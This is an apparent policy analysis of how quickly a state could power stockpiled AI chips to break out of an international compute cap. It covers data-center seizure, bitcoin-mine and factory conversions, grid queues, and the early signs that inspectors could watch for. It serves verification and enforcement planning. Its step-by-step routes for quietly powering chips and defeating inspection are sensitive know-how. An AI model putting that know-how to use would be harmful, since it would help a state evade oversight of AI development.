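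Setting a chip's power limit too low can increase the energy it uses for the same work. In Meta's data, the GB200's memory speed held steady down to 1,000 W, then fell 15 percent at 800 W. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested trained models on chips of the same generation at limits from 300 to 600 W. With a single request, speed held at about 48 tokens (short pieces of text) a second down to 400 W. At 300 W it fell by a factor of 3.1, and each token took 2.5 times as much energy as at 400 W. But when the system served four requests a second, 300 W gave the lowest energy per token, by about 4 percent. In earlier studies reviewed in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), molecular simulations on older chips also slowed only under tight limits.

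Operators also have to cap power evenly across chips. In most large training runs, every chip finishes a step before any starts the next, so one throttled chip slows the rest. Meta's control software therefore lowers the power limit on every rack behind a switchboard once that switchboard reaches 97 percent of its capacity.

### Which chips to power first

A state with more chips than it can run would start with those that do the most computing per megawatt. With computing measured by peak 8-bit speed, the order is Vera Rubin, GB200, H100, then Huawei's Ascends.

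Suppose a state has 20,000 GB200-class chips, 100,000 H100s and a 100 MW power supply. A 10^26 FLOP training run would take about 32 days if H100s used all 100 MW. The 20,000 GB200s could finish it in about 33 days on half the power. Adding H100s on the remaining 50 MW would cut the run to 22 days in theory, but the faster chips would sit idle for part of each step while the slower ones finished. The simpler plan is to train on the GB200s and use the remaining 50 MW to run experiments on H100s.

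A state might have enough of its best chips to fill a site without using the others. On the mix worked out in the previous section, the smuggled stock in China would include about 127,000 GB200-class chips, and a 20 MW site needs 8,100. An analyst who used the average efficiency of the whole stockpile would overestimate how long such a site needed for a given amount of computing.

Newer chips do not always save energy, though. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) compared H100s with the older A100s on a weather-forecasting model. With 16 chips, the H100s finished in 32 hours and the A100s in 43, yet both used about 145 kWh. A new chip reaches its datasheet efficiency only if the software uses its strengths, such as fast low-precision arithmetic. In the same experiments, spreading the work across 32 H100s instead of 4 cut the time about fivefold but raised energy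 use by half. Reliability may matter too. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that no laboratory had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, partly because the connections inside the racks kept failing. A state in a hurry might prefer older chips that its engineers already know how to run.

### What a slow run costs

The first drawback of running fewer chips is delay. A state with 20 MW today and 200 MW on order would finish a training run on H100s sooner by waiting for the larger supply, if it arrives within 143 days, because the run would then take only 16 days. The state could start on the small supply and move the partly trained model over later, but this saves little time. If the 200 MW arrives after 60 days, starting early moves the finish from day 76 to day 70. A small supply shortens breakout substantially only when a larger one is many months away.

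A longer run also gives other governments more time to find it. If inspectors had a 1 percent chance of discovering a site on any given day, they would catch a 159-day run about four times in five and a 16-day run about one time in seven. The real daily chance would differ between the two sites because a smaller site is harder to see, and inspectors could also discover either site during construction, before the run began.

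Developing a model takes far more computing than the final run, since researchers must test ideas and many runs fail. At Patel and Nishball's cost of $1.42 per H100-hour, a 10^26 run costs about $57 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. That would cover about 170 such runs, though much of it went to serving customers. If a state's experiments took ten times the computing of its final run, 20 MW of H100s would need more than four years for the experiments alone. A state that copied published or stolen methods would need many fewer experiments, and it could spread them over small sites that need no fast link to each other. An analyst should add a separate FLOP allowance for experiments and explain its size.

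Running fewer chips for longer also helps much less once a state wants to use the model widely. A state can wait months for a single training run to finish, but if it wants a hundred thousand AI copies working at once, it needs enough power to run them all. In the most efficient setting tested in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, each token took about 1.2 joules, so a megawatt of server power yields roughly 860,000 tokens a second. Larger models take more energy per token, but for any given model, ten times the output needs ten times the power. Chip generation matters more for running a model than for training one. *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims up to 50 times more output per megawatt from Nvidia's GB300 racks than from the H100's generation on one model, and a further gain of up to ten times from Vera Rubin on another. These are the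 vendor's best cases, but even a fraction of those gains would give a state reason to save its newest chips for running the model.

The leading companies' fleets are much larger than any single training run needs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had under 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, many times the 100,000 chips in the example. A state that wanted to match these companies in using AI as well as training it would have to power closer to its whole stockpile. Switching that on could take years, even if the first model took months.

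All the run lengths above assume that the chips can work as one cluster. Meta's 150 MW site connects the chips in its five buildings, each about 30 MW, through a dedicated network that has three layers of switches and uses 8 to 9 percent of the site's power. With conventional methods, ten 20 MW sites joined only by ordinary internet links cannot work as a 200 MW cluster, so each would need five months for its own 10^26 run. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training over slow links to improve, which would make a compute limit harder to enforce. Until a state can train this way at scale, an analyst should apply the formula to the largest group of chips on a fast network, and count smaller sites toward experiments or running finished models.

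## Using sites that already have power: data centers, bitcoin mines and factories

A state that installs its chips at sites that already have power avoids the queue for a new grid connection and the wait for turbines, so an analyst should look for such sites first. How long this takes depends on what equipment the site lacks between its transformers and the chips. A running AI data center has all of it, while a closed factory may have little more than a high-voltage connection.

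### Declared data centers

Chips already running permitted work in a monitored data center would not have to wait for power. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 working H100s, it could start a forbidden run the same day and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days. Satellite images would show no construction, because the site would need none.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave many such sites in place. Large data centers could remain privately owned and keep running older models for customers. According to the draft's commentary, some declared buildings may need extra capacity before they can take in chips from smaller clusters, so complying with the agreement could add powered halls.

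Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable as a last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. This works only while the inspectors, or people who answer to them, control the switch, since a government that has expelled them can turn the power back on. A lock inside the chip would last longer, and four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some form of kill switch. But Scher and colleagues expect locks that can withstand a capable state to take two to five years to develop, and fitting them to existing chips could take another one to two. Until then, enforcement after an expulsion depends on sanctions, sabotage or force. Scher and colleagues argue that gathering chips in a few known places makes them easier to disable, and that a government is less likely to cheat if it expects its chips to be disabled.

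Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, thinks this kind of deterrence is fragile. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares a large monitored fleet to firewood stacked inside a city with a fire at its gates. He is criticizing the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would pause most software progress from about 2030 while letting computing capacity grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, all that hardware could be used for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster.

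Davidson starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the computing power makes such an explosion about five times faster. At that rate, a hundredfold increase makes it 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough hardware to try it, and each would have a reason to move first.

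Plan A's answer to the problem is "mutually assured compute destruction." American data centers would sit in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working unless China kept sending encrypted permission messages. Chinese data centers would sit in Canada on the same terms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan also addresses the problem in a supplement.

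Davidson doubts that the threat would work. A cheat might corrupt the monitoring, disable the locks in advance or copy its models elsewhere before the strike. He worries most that the other side would not strike at all. Fear of retaliation deters countries from nuclear attacks, and it would also discourage China from destroying American data centers if it expected to lose its own. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, and American retaliation would do enormous damage to its own economy. He suggests capping hardware instead and letting software advance slowly, although he concedes that software leaks to secret projects more easily and that the resulting models may be harder to supervise.

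The speed-up figures are the weakest part of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy points out that some research steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, more chips will not produce it sooner, so a year's progress is unlikely to fit into a day. But the objection to Plan A does not depend on those figures, because diverting a running fleet takes hours even if the research that follows takes months. The objection applies less to the draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows limits on yearly chip production and so need not let the fleet grow ten-thousandfold.

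Plan A also includes a stockpile. Davidson mentions that countries would keep some chips in "cold storage", out of reach of the destruction, in proportion to what they owned before the deal: 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. If both sides carried out their threats, these chips would survive but the powered halls would not, so the chips' owners would have to find electricity elsewhere.

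Seizing declared sites can still fail if the chips lock, another government strikes, or a private operator's staff refuse to cooperate. A government that took over commercial data centers would also cut off the businesses using them, and cloud customers would notice within hours. Earlier signs of a seizure include blocked inspection visits, cameras that go dark, and chips arriving without the 14 days' notice that the draft agreement requires.

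### Stored chips in ordinary data centers

Most data centers run websites, databases and company software on ordinary processors, and a compute cap would not restrict them. A state could replace servers in these buildings with stored accelerators. The buildings already have cooling, backup power and fiber.

Meta has openly converted existing data centers to run AI chips. According to The Information, a technology news outlet, Meta sent engineers into five of its traditional data centers in New Albany, Ohio, to replace racks of ordinary processors with GPUs. Meta described the work as taking a matter of months. A state working in someone else's buildings would probably need longer, because Meta had skilled crews, a free choice of equipment and buildings it had designed itself.

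The main difficulty with older halls is that they supply little power to each rack. Suppose a hall has 30 MW of IT power and can supply and cool 12 kW per rack. Each of its 2,500 racks can take one eight-chip H100 server, which draws 10.2 kW. The resulting 20,000 H100s need about 29 MW of IT power including networking, which is almost all of the hall's supply. But the servers are spread across more racks than in a purpose-built AI hall, which would put several in each, so they need longer cables and more expensive optical links. A GB200 rack draws 120 kW and uses liquid cooling, so the same hall would need new pipes and much thicker power feeds to house one.

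A state that holds mostly H100s can therefore use this route for tens of thousands of chips without building anything. A state whose best chips are in GB200 or Vera Rubin racks would have to rebuild the halls or leave those chips in storage. The early signs are indirect, such as an operator retiring working servers years early, moving its customers to other sites, or buying far more high-speed network equipment than ordinary processors need. China has an advantage here because it has many underused data centers.

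### What a bitcoin mine has and what it lacks

Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running chips that guess at a number trillions of times a second. Those chips can do nothing else, so a state could not train a model on them, but it could use the mine's power supply. Miners look for cheap electricity and connect large loads, so a typical site has its own substation, transformers that step the voltage down to a level that server power supplies accept, and a contract for tens or hundreds of megawatts.

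A 100 MW mine could supply about 53,000 H100s at 1.9 kW each, a figure that includes cooling the owner would have to add. Most mines have little cooling beyond fans that pull outside air through a shed or shipping container, because mining machines tolerate heat and dust that would shorten the life of an AI server. Mines have few or no backup generators, because a miner that loses power for an hour loses only an hour's income. They need very little internet capacity, and their machines hardly communicate with one another, whereas a training cluster needs thousands of fast links inside the building.

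Converting a mine involves these steps:

1. Crews disconnect the mining machines and remove them, leaving the substation, transformers and main switchgear in place.
2. Engineers decide whether the building can stay. H100 servers need clean air at a controlled temperature, and a loaded GB200 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes. A shed with open sides usually fails on the first count, so many owners put up a new building on the same land.
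3. Contractors install the cooling. Air-cooled H100 servers need air handlers and often chillers, and GB200 racks need pipes carrying liquid to every rack.
4. Electricians run new power lines to the racks and, if the customer wants them, add batteries and generators.
5. Technicians install servers, storage and fiber, then test the cluster under load.

Commercial owners need backup generators because their customers pay for near-perfect reliability. A government in a hurry could skip the generators and accept some outages, because a training program saves its progress at intervals and loses only the work since the last save when the power fails.

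A bitcoin mine converted to run AI chips might have to accept power shutoffs, because many mines get cheap power by agreeing to switch off when the grid is short. Riot Platforms, which runs a large mine at Rockdale, Texas, earned $31.7 million in credits this way in August 2023, more than it made from mining that month. If a converted site had to stay off 5 percent of the time, a 159-day training run would take about eight days longer. Training clusters also draw power less steadily than mines, so a utility that planned for a steady load may require batteries or other equipment to smooth out the swings.

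### How long conversions have taken

Core Scientific, an American bitcoin mining company, has carried out the best-documented conversion. In June 2024 it agreed to provide about 200 MW to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, and later agreements raised the total to about 590 MW. The table tracks the capacity that customers were paying for.

| Period | Months since the first large contract | Capacity billed (MW) |
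|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 13–15 | about 40 (estimated from revenue) |
| End of March 2026 | 22 | 225 |
| End of June 2026 | 25 | 395 |
| Mid-July 2026 | 25 | 437 |
| Third-quarter report, November 2026 | 29 | 485 |

The 2026 figures up to July come from the company's second-quarter results (Core Scientific, 2026), and the last figure comes from NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). The 2025 estimate is based on Blockspace's *Core Scientific releases Q3 2025 earnings, reports 45% boost to AI revenue*, which gives $15 million of AI revenue for that quarter. In July 2026 the company was earning about $1.45 million a year per megawatt, and at that rate the 2025 revenue corresponds to roughly 40 MW.

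Progress was slow for more than a year and then fast. Between the end of March and mid-July 2026 the company added 212 MW, or about 60 MW a month. If this is IT power, as is usual in such leases, each month's addition could run about 42,000 H100s. Crews had started on many halls at the same time, and they came into service close together.

Core Scientific had more electricity available than it could yet use for AI. Blockspace reports that the company cut its own mining by 20 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, from 20.4 to 16.3 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses), and the mining it hosted for others by 27 percent. At about 25 MW per exahash per second, a reasonable figure for machines of that period, this freed around 120 MW. Only about 40 MW was earning AI revenue by then, so much of the freed power probably could not be used until buildings and cooling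 were ready. There was a similar gap later. Core Scientific announced with its fourth-quarter 2025 results that it had energized about 350 MW for CoreWeave, but it was billing for only 225 MW at the end of March.

Core Scientific expects to deliver the full 590 MW by early 2027, more than two and a half years after the first contract. Chowdhary (2026), in *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026*, reports that the company will finish leaving mining in the fourth quarter of 2026.

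Three other miners show how much the starting point matters.

| Site | Contract | AI capacity in the contract | First capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner, New York | December 2024, Core42 | 60 MW | about 20 MW in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Galaxy, Helios, Texas | March 2025, CoreWeave | 133 MW in the first phase | planned for the first half of 2026 |
| IREN, Childress, Texas | November 2025, Microsoft | 200 MW | planned in stages through 2026 |

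TeraWulf had an unusual advantage because its site is on the grounds of a closed coal plant, where the grid could already carry a power station's output. Its first building took seven to nine months from the contract. Galaxy bought Helios as a mine in 2022 and planned to spend a year or more on the first phase. IREN had both land and power at Childress but put up new liquid-cooled buildings for Microsoft's chips. The work was simpler at Prince George in British Columbia, where IREN replaced the mining machines in existing halls with air-cooled Nvidia servers.

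A government with stored H100s would want to copy the Prince George conversion. If it had also stored servers, racks and cooling equipment, it could plausibly have the chips running at a 100 MW bitcoin mine in three to six months. Without the cooling equipment, TeraWulf's seven to nine months is a better guide. For a portfolio of sites, the closest comparison is Core Scientific's two years.

### What a conversion costs

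A bitcoin mine has little of what an AI data center needs, so converting one is expensive, though the cost is unlikely to stop a state. A simple mine costs well under $1 million per megawatt to build. Galaxy financed the first phase at Helios with a $1.4 billion loan that covered 80 percent of the cost. That implies a total of about $1.75 billion, or $13 million for each of the 133 MW of IT power, excluding chips. Most of that money goes into the building, cooling, backup power and electrical equipment that the mine did not have.

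An approved grid connection is worth a lot of money in itself, because a buyer without one has to join the queue. In early 2026 Core Scientific paid about $233 million for a site in Hunt County, Texas, that should support about 430 MW, or $0.54 million per megawatt. The purchase was mainly land and an approved schedule for drawing more power from the Texas grid over time.

A state could cut the cost considerably by dropping the backup systems and using the existing halls. But if it is also short of chillers or switchgear, it will not be able to buy them quickly, even if it has the money.

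### How many mines there are

The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 US cryptocurrency mining sites in early 2024. It had power figures for 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW, an average of about 100 MW each. At 1.9 kW per chip, those 101 sites could power about 5.4 million H100s, so a stockpile of one million would need less than a fifth of their capacity.

No later official count exists. The agency dropped a compulsory survey of miners within weeks, after Riot and a Texas industry group sued to stop it. Since then, the large American mining companies have been turning mines into AI data centers. Core Scientific had leased about 1.1 GW by July 2026, including 530 MW across five sites under 15-year agreements with the chipmaker AMD. The stock of mines in the United States is therefore shrinking as more sites become ready for AI. A converted mine takes far less time to fill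 with stored chips than an unconverted one.

For other countries, estimates are based on computing speed rather than on individual sites. Blockspace put the worldwide network at 1,103 exahashes per second in late 2025. At about 20 MW per exahash per second, a rough average for machines in use, that is about 22 GW. Hashrate Index, a mining data service, put the United States at somewhat over a third of the network at about that time, Russia at about a sixth and China at perhaps an eighth, despite China's 2021 ban on mining. Those shares equal roughly 8 GW in the United States, 3.5 GW in Russia and just under 3 GW in China. The country figures are rough because miners can disguise their location.

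On paper, the mines in either Russia or China have enough power for more than a million H100s. But China's illegal mines are presumably small and scattered, and a state would have to lay dedicated fiber between its mines before a single training run could use several of them. The Information describes how Google connects data centers in Ohio and across Nebraska and Iowa with massive fiber cables so that they can train as one system.

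Conversions go wrong when the hall turns out to be unusable, the cooling equipment arrives late, or the utility refuses the new load. The early signs of a conversion are easier to see than at an ordinary data center. A site that stops mining sells or scraps thousands of machines, and then chillers, pipework and fiber crews arrive at a site that never needed them. If a large share of a country's mines closed at once, the worldwide mining rate would fall visibly within days, although a drop in the bitcoin price or a heat wave can do the same.

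### Factories and unused substations

Some factories use as much electricity as the largest AI data centers. Aluminum smelters are the clearest example, because they separate the metal from its ore with a continuous electric current. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 MWh, so a smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 MW. The Tomago smelter in Australia draws about 950 MW, enough for 500,000 H100s.

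The useful part of a smelter is its high-voltage connection. The equipment that converts the supply to very high-amperage direct current for smelting can't be used to power servers. An AI site would need its own transformers to lower the voltage, along with cooling and usually a new building, so taking over a smelter avoids the wait for a transmission line but not most of the construction.

Closed factories can make good sites, but not all of them have enough power. Riot built its Rockdale mine, one of the largest in the world, beside a closed Alcoa smelter in Texas. Google bought a disused paper mill in Hamina, Finland, in 2009 and opened a data center there in 2011. xAI put Colossus 1 into a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis and had 100,000 H100s running 122 days after starting work. But an appliance factory uses little electricity, and the connection could supply only a small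 fraction of what the chips needed, so xAI made up the difference with mobile gas turbines. An analyst should therefore check a factory's past power draw before counting it as a powered site, even if the building is large.

The best sites have a grid connection that nobody has used. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn planned a huge display factory at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and a utility built one of the country's largest substations to serve it. Foxconn then backed out, and Microsoft took over the supply for a data center it calls Fairwater. According to The Information, Fairwater was running more than 350 MW of AI work by early 2026 and could reach 2 GW. At 2.5 kW of facility power per chip, 350 MW would run about 140,000 GB200-class chips.

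Even so, Microsoft had bought its first land there in 2023, and it still needed roughly three years for planning, construction and installation even though the substation was finished. A government could move faster, since it would not need local approval or a commercial-grade building, but it would still need time to build halls and install cooling for hundreds of megawatts.

Other abandoned projects offer a similar advantage. Landon Lill, a lawyer who arranges power for AI sites, told The Information that developers now look for "somebody that had a power connection" but had not got their project fully under way. Several are taking over wind and solar projects meant for green hydrogen, a fuel made by splitting water with renewable electricity. The industrial gas company Air Products walked away from one in Wilbarger County, Texas, where the power producer AES had already arranged land and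 grid connections. AES will now build renewable plants there for a Google data center. As of early 2026 no AI was running at any of these former hydrogen sites, so they shorten the wait for a grid connection but do not yet count as powered.

Attempts to run AI chips on a factory's existing power supply fail most often because the grid connection is smaller than the factory's reputation suggests, or because the utility has already promised the capacity to someone else. The clearest early sign of a conversion is a large power contract that changes hands with no new industrial customer to explain it. Other signs are orders for step-down transformers at a closed plant and a factory that closes while its product is still selling at a good price.

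### Ordering industry to use less

A government can also free electricity by ordering factories that are still running to use less. China has done this with its smelters, and several other countries have done it with many kinds of users.

Britain limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week from January to March 1974, during a coal dispute. In 2008 South Africa's state utility, Eskom, told the big mining companies that it could not guarantee their supply. The gold and platinum mines stopped work for about five days and then restarted on reduced power. In May 2011, after an earthquake had shut down many of Japan's nuclear reactors, the government ordered large users around Tokyo and in the northeast to cut their peak demand by 15 percent that summer, starting on July 1. In January 2022 Kazakhstan's grid operator cut off the country's bitcoin miners altogether during a power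 shortage.

These governments issued their orders to prevent blackouts, not to power something new, but the orders show how fast this route can work. Kazakhstan needed days, and Japan gave companies several weeks to prepare. A government that saw an emergency could probably free hundreds of megawatts within a month.

Cutting a factory's electricity use frees power at the factory's substation, which may be far from the chips. A 15 percent cut at a 950 MW smelter frees about 140 MW, enough for about 75,000 H100s. If the chips are 300 kilometers away, the grid has to carry the power to them, and the substation at their end needs spare capacity. Ordered cuts therefore help most where a powered data center hall already exists and the region is short of generation, and do little for chips stored in a warehouse.

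Smelters are also slow to restart, because the metal freezes in the pots if the current stops for more than a few hours, and restarting a line can then take months. A government can reduce a smelter's power or shut the plant for good, but taking all of its power for a three-week training run would lose much of the plant's output for the year. The government would do better to cut power to industries that restart easily, such as bitcoin mines or electric steel furnaces, which melt scrap in batches.

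Government-ordered power cuts are the hardest of these routes to keep quiet. Companies have to tell customers about missed deliveries, workers go home, and traders notice when metal output falls. A cut may still be an ambiguous warning, because governments also order cuts during droughts, heat waves and fuel shortages. It is a stronger warning in a region with plenty of generation and no weather to explain it.

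## Waiting for a new grid connection

A country with more chips than its powered sites can hold has to connect new sites to the grid. This commonly takes three to seven years in the United States. Much of the delay comes from studies, negotiations and waiting behind other applicants, which a government could shorten by decree. The rest is construction, which it could speed up but not eliminate.

### From application to energizing

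A large new user goes through five stages to connect to the grid. The times below for applications, agreements, substations and energizing are rough because they vary with the utility and the site.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The user gives the utility a location, a size in megawatts and a start date | Weeks | Paperwork |
| Load study | Engineers simulate the grid with the new user on it | 90 days to two years | Paperwork |
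| Agreement and deposits | The user signs for the upgrades and puts down money | One to several months | Paperwork |
| Construction | Crews build a substation and any new lines | One to three years for a substation, four to eight for a long line | Physical, plus permits |
| Energizing | Crews test the protective equipment, then the user raises its draw in steps | Weeks | Physical |

In the load study, engineers model the grid at its busiest hour, then remove one line or transformer at a time and check whether the rest can still carry the power. If something overloads, they add an upgrade to the list. They also check what would happen if the user suddenly stopped drawing power from the grid. On July 22, 2026, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators at once after a routine fault, according to PJM (2026), which runs the grid in 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois.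 This disturbed voltage and frequency well beyond the immediate area.

The simulation takes weeks, but the full study takes longer because each new request changes the results for the next one and engineers must redo the work when applicants drop out. PJM's studies currently take two years, according to its November 2026 notice. The American Public Power Association reported that the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid from Oklahoma to North Dakota, allows 90 days to study and approve large users that come with new or existing power plants nearby.

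Deposits protect other customers, who would otherwise pay for the upgrades if a project collapsed. The construction schedule then depends heavily on when transformers and switchgear arrive. If the study calls for a new high-voltage line, building it takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the International Energy Agency's 2025 report on energy and AI. Much of that time is spent on routes, land and permits.

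### What the published waits measure

Published figures for the wait differ mainly because they use different start and end points. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, has the broadest comparison between countries. It estimates the time to first operation for a 100 MW AI data center, usually counting from the project's announcement. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) is the source of the widely quoted wait of 36 to 84 months for grid infrastructure, which it compares with the 12 to 24 months needed to build the data center itself.

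| Place | Published time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 months | Announcement to first chips running, averaged over grid and on-site power |
| United States, grid only | 30 months | The same, for sites that wait for the grid |
| United States, Rabobank | 36–84 months | Time for the grid to deliver power to a site |
| Central Ohio | About six years from late 2025 | Earliest reliable service for 13 GW of new data centers |
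| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | As for the United States, before any delay from the war with Iran |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | As for the United States |
| South Korea | 40 months | As for the United States |
| Germany | 42 months | As for the United States |
| Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin | 7–10 years | Average wait for a grid connection, from the research group Ember |

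The Carnegie times are short partly because they leave out early planning, as companies tend to announce a project once they have a permit. They also end when the first chips run, and the paper allows another year to reach the full 100 MW. Its American sample comes from Epoch AI's list of very large projects, which may overrepresent fast ones. The 23 American projects on that list, excluding three without start dates, averaged 25 months on grid power and 13 with on-site plants. The paper raises these averages to 30 and 18 months because the queues have grown since. It expresses less confidence in its figures for other countries.

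OpenAI's Abilene site had its first 147 MW in 13 months, while the data center company Colt took six years to open a 100 MW site in Mumbai. These times aren't directly comparable because they have different starting points. Colt's six years are counted from the purchase of the land.

Rabobank's range has a different weakness. To show how long connections take, the bank cites a national average of about five years from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, but that average is for power plants, not electricity customers, and it includes the time spent finding buyers and building the plant. The long end of the range is still realistic for customers in places where the grid is crowded. AEP Ohio, a utility that serves much of central Ohio, told PJM in late 2025 that it could not reliably supply any of its 13 GW of new data center load until the last quarter of 2031.

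Property brokers also quote average waits of more than four years in the main data center markets, but those figures apply to customers who insist on a crowded hub such as northern Virginia. A government with stored chips could put them wherever the grid had room, and 30 months is a better guide to how long an ordinary company waits there.

In Britain, new grid connections take roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

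### New rules for large users in the United States

Federal and state governments have been trying to shorten these waits, with little effect so far. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, to consider national rules for connecting users of 20 MW or more. According to the law firm White & Case, his proposal would have made these users pay for all the grid upgrades they caused.

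On June 18, 2026, FERC took a region-by-region approach, ordering the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large users or change them. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the order sent to PJM, suggests counting a site as a large load if it draws at least 50 MW and connects above 69 kilovolts. In *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, Wilson and Li (2026) write that FERC wants studies in 60 to 90 days, deposits that rise as a project advances, and temporary service while crews finish the upgrades, though they expect little immediate effect.

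The regions differ widely in how many of these rules they already have. SPP has most of them. PJM had no rules specific to large loads, and neither did New England, where few data centers have applied. In California the utilities, not the grid operator, handle connections. New York's operator planned to file its main changes by December 2026 and its changes for users located beside power plants in 2027.

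On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that would have let the grid operator cut power to large users that brought no new generation with them. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). On November 16, PJM filed a new proposal to study new power plants and large users together in a single one-year review, and asked FERC to rule by mid-March 2027. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) covers the proposal along with other operators' filings. A group of corporate electricity buyers objects that the combined review would slow connections, as *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026) argues.

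Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). A 2025 state law requires new users of 75 MW or more to pay for their connection studies and to accept power cuts in an emergency. But in June 2026 regulators approved a faster process that studies connection requests in batches. By then developers had asked for 438 GW, almost 90 percent of it for data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). That is about five times the state's record demand of roughly 85 GW, set in 2023.

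On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data center connections to the ERCOT grid until ERCOT had audited the projects in line, and ERCOT postponed its first batch. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, warned that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of demand (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT said it would finish the audit by December (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*).

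### What a government in a hurry could remove

One official imposed the Texas pause with a single order, and an order could also move a site to the front of the queue. Most of the queue consists of other people's projects, many of them speculative, so a state that gave its own site priority would skip nearly all of the wait. It could also pay for the upgrades itself, which would avoid deposits and disputes over who pays.

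Some governments can also override permit requirements and local objections. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications, DCD reported. An American governor cannot easily overrule a vote like that, but many national governments could, and wartime powers allow them to seize land for a power line or substation.

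Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100 MW American data center about $550 million, more than a doubling of its electricity price would. Developers therefore already pay to speed up whatever they can, and the delays that money can't shorten come from rules, queues and physical work. A determined state has an advantage over developers only in dealing with rules and queues.

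Removing rules may speed up projects only to a point. Projects in the UAE face fewer regulatory obstacles than American ones, yet by the Carnegie estimate they take only about two months less. This is probably because building and equipping a large data center takes about 22 months, so the grid may no longer determine how long projects there take.

A state would be unwise to skip the load study, because an overload could black out the region, including the new site. But engineers could finish the study in a few weeks if they had one favored site to study and no other applicants to account for.

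### Accepting cuts at peak times

Another obstacle is the rule that supply must be firm, meaning the grid can serve the user at the busiest hour of the year even when a major line is out of service. Under PJM's older rules, a large data center that wants firm service probably has to wait until crews complete every upgrade needed to serve it, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. The existing lines have spare capacity at most other hours. A user with a flexible connection starts earlier and agrees to cut its draw or switch to its own generators when the grid is short of capacity.

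SPP sells such a service. Utility Dive reported that FERC has let SPP supply large users from spare transmission capacity for up to seven years while they arrange firm service, provided they accept cuts in grid emergencies. Seven years is far longer than any training run in the earlier examples. SPP's large users must also let the operator disconnect them remotely and may not change their draw by more than 20 MW per minute, according to Climate Solutions Law. A 200 MW cluster would therefore take at least ten minutes to reach full power.

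Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 how much new demand the American grid could take if new users sometimes cut their power use. They compared hourly demand with past seasonal peaks in 22 regions that cover about 95 percent of the country's peak load. If new users gave up 0.25 percent of the energy they would use running at full power all year, the regions could add about 76 GW of demand without raising those peaks. At 1 percent, they could add 126 GW. The cuts would last about two hours on average, and the new users could often keep running at half power or more during them.

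A cut of 0.25 percent would lengthen the 159-day run on 20 MW from the earlier example by about ten hours, and a 1 percent cut would lengthen it by less than two days. At 1.9 kW per chip, 76 GW could power 40 million H100s, nearly twice the world's stock of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

The Duke estimate shows that a country like the United States has plenty of electricity for a stockpile, but it covers generation across whole regions and does not test whether local lines can carry the power to a particular site. A flexible connection saves the years that large grid upgrades take, but the site itself still needs work, including a substation.

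### The physical minimum

No matter how many rules a state waives, someone must still install a transformer and circuit breakers, run a line to the nearest strong point on the grid, and test the equipment that disconnects the site during a fault. xAI's first data center in Memphis gives a rough idea of how quickly this can be done under ordinary rules. The company announced the site in June 2024, and the board of the federal Tennessee Valley Authority approved 150 MW in November. The substation that delivered the power came into service in May 2025, eleven months after the announcement and six months after the approval.

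A government with its own transformers in storage could probably do the same job in three to six months at a site beside a substation with spare capacity. That would supply 100 to 200 MW, enough for roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. A fleet of 10,000 needs less than 20 MW, and many existing substations could supply that much over a few kilometers of ordinary local line, perhaps within weeks. That is well below FERC's proposed 50 MW threshold, so the lead times for large users are a poor guide to how long the smaller fleet would wait.

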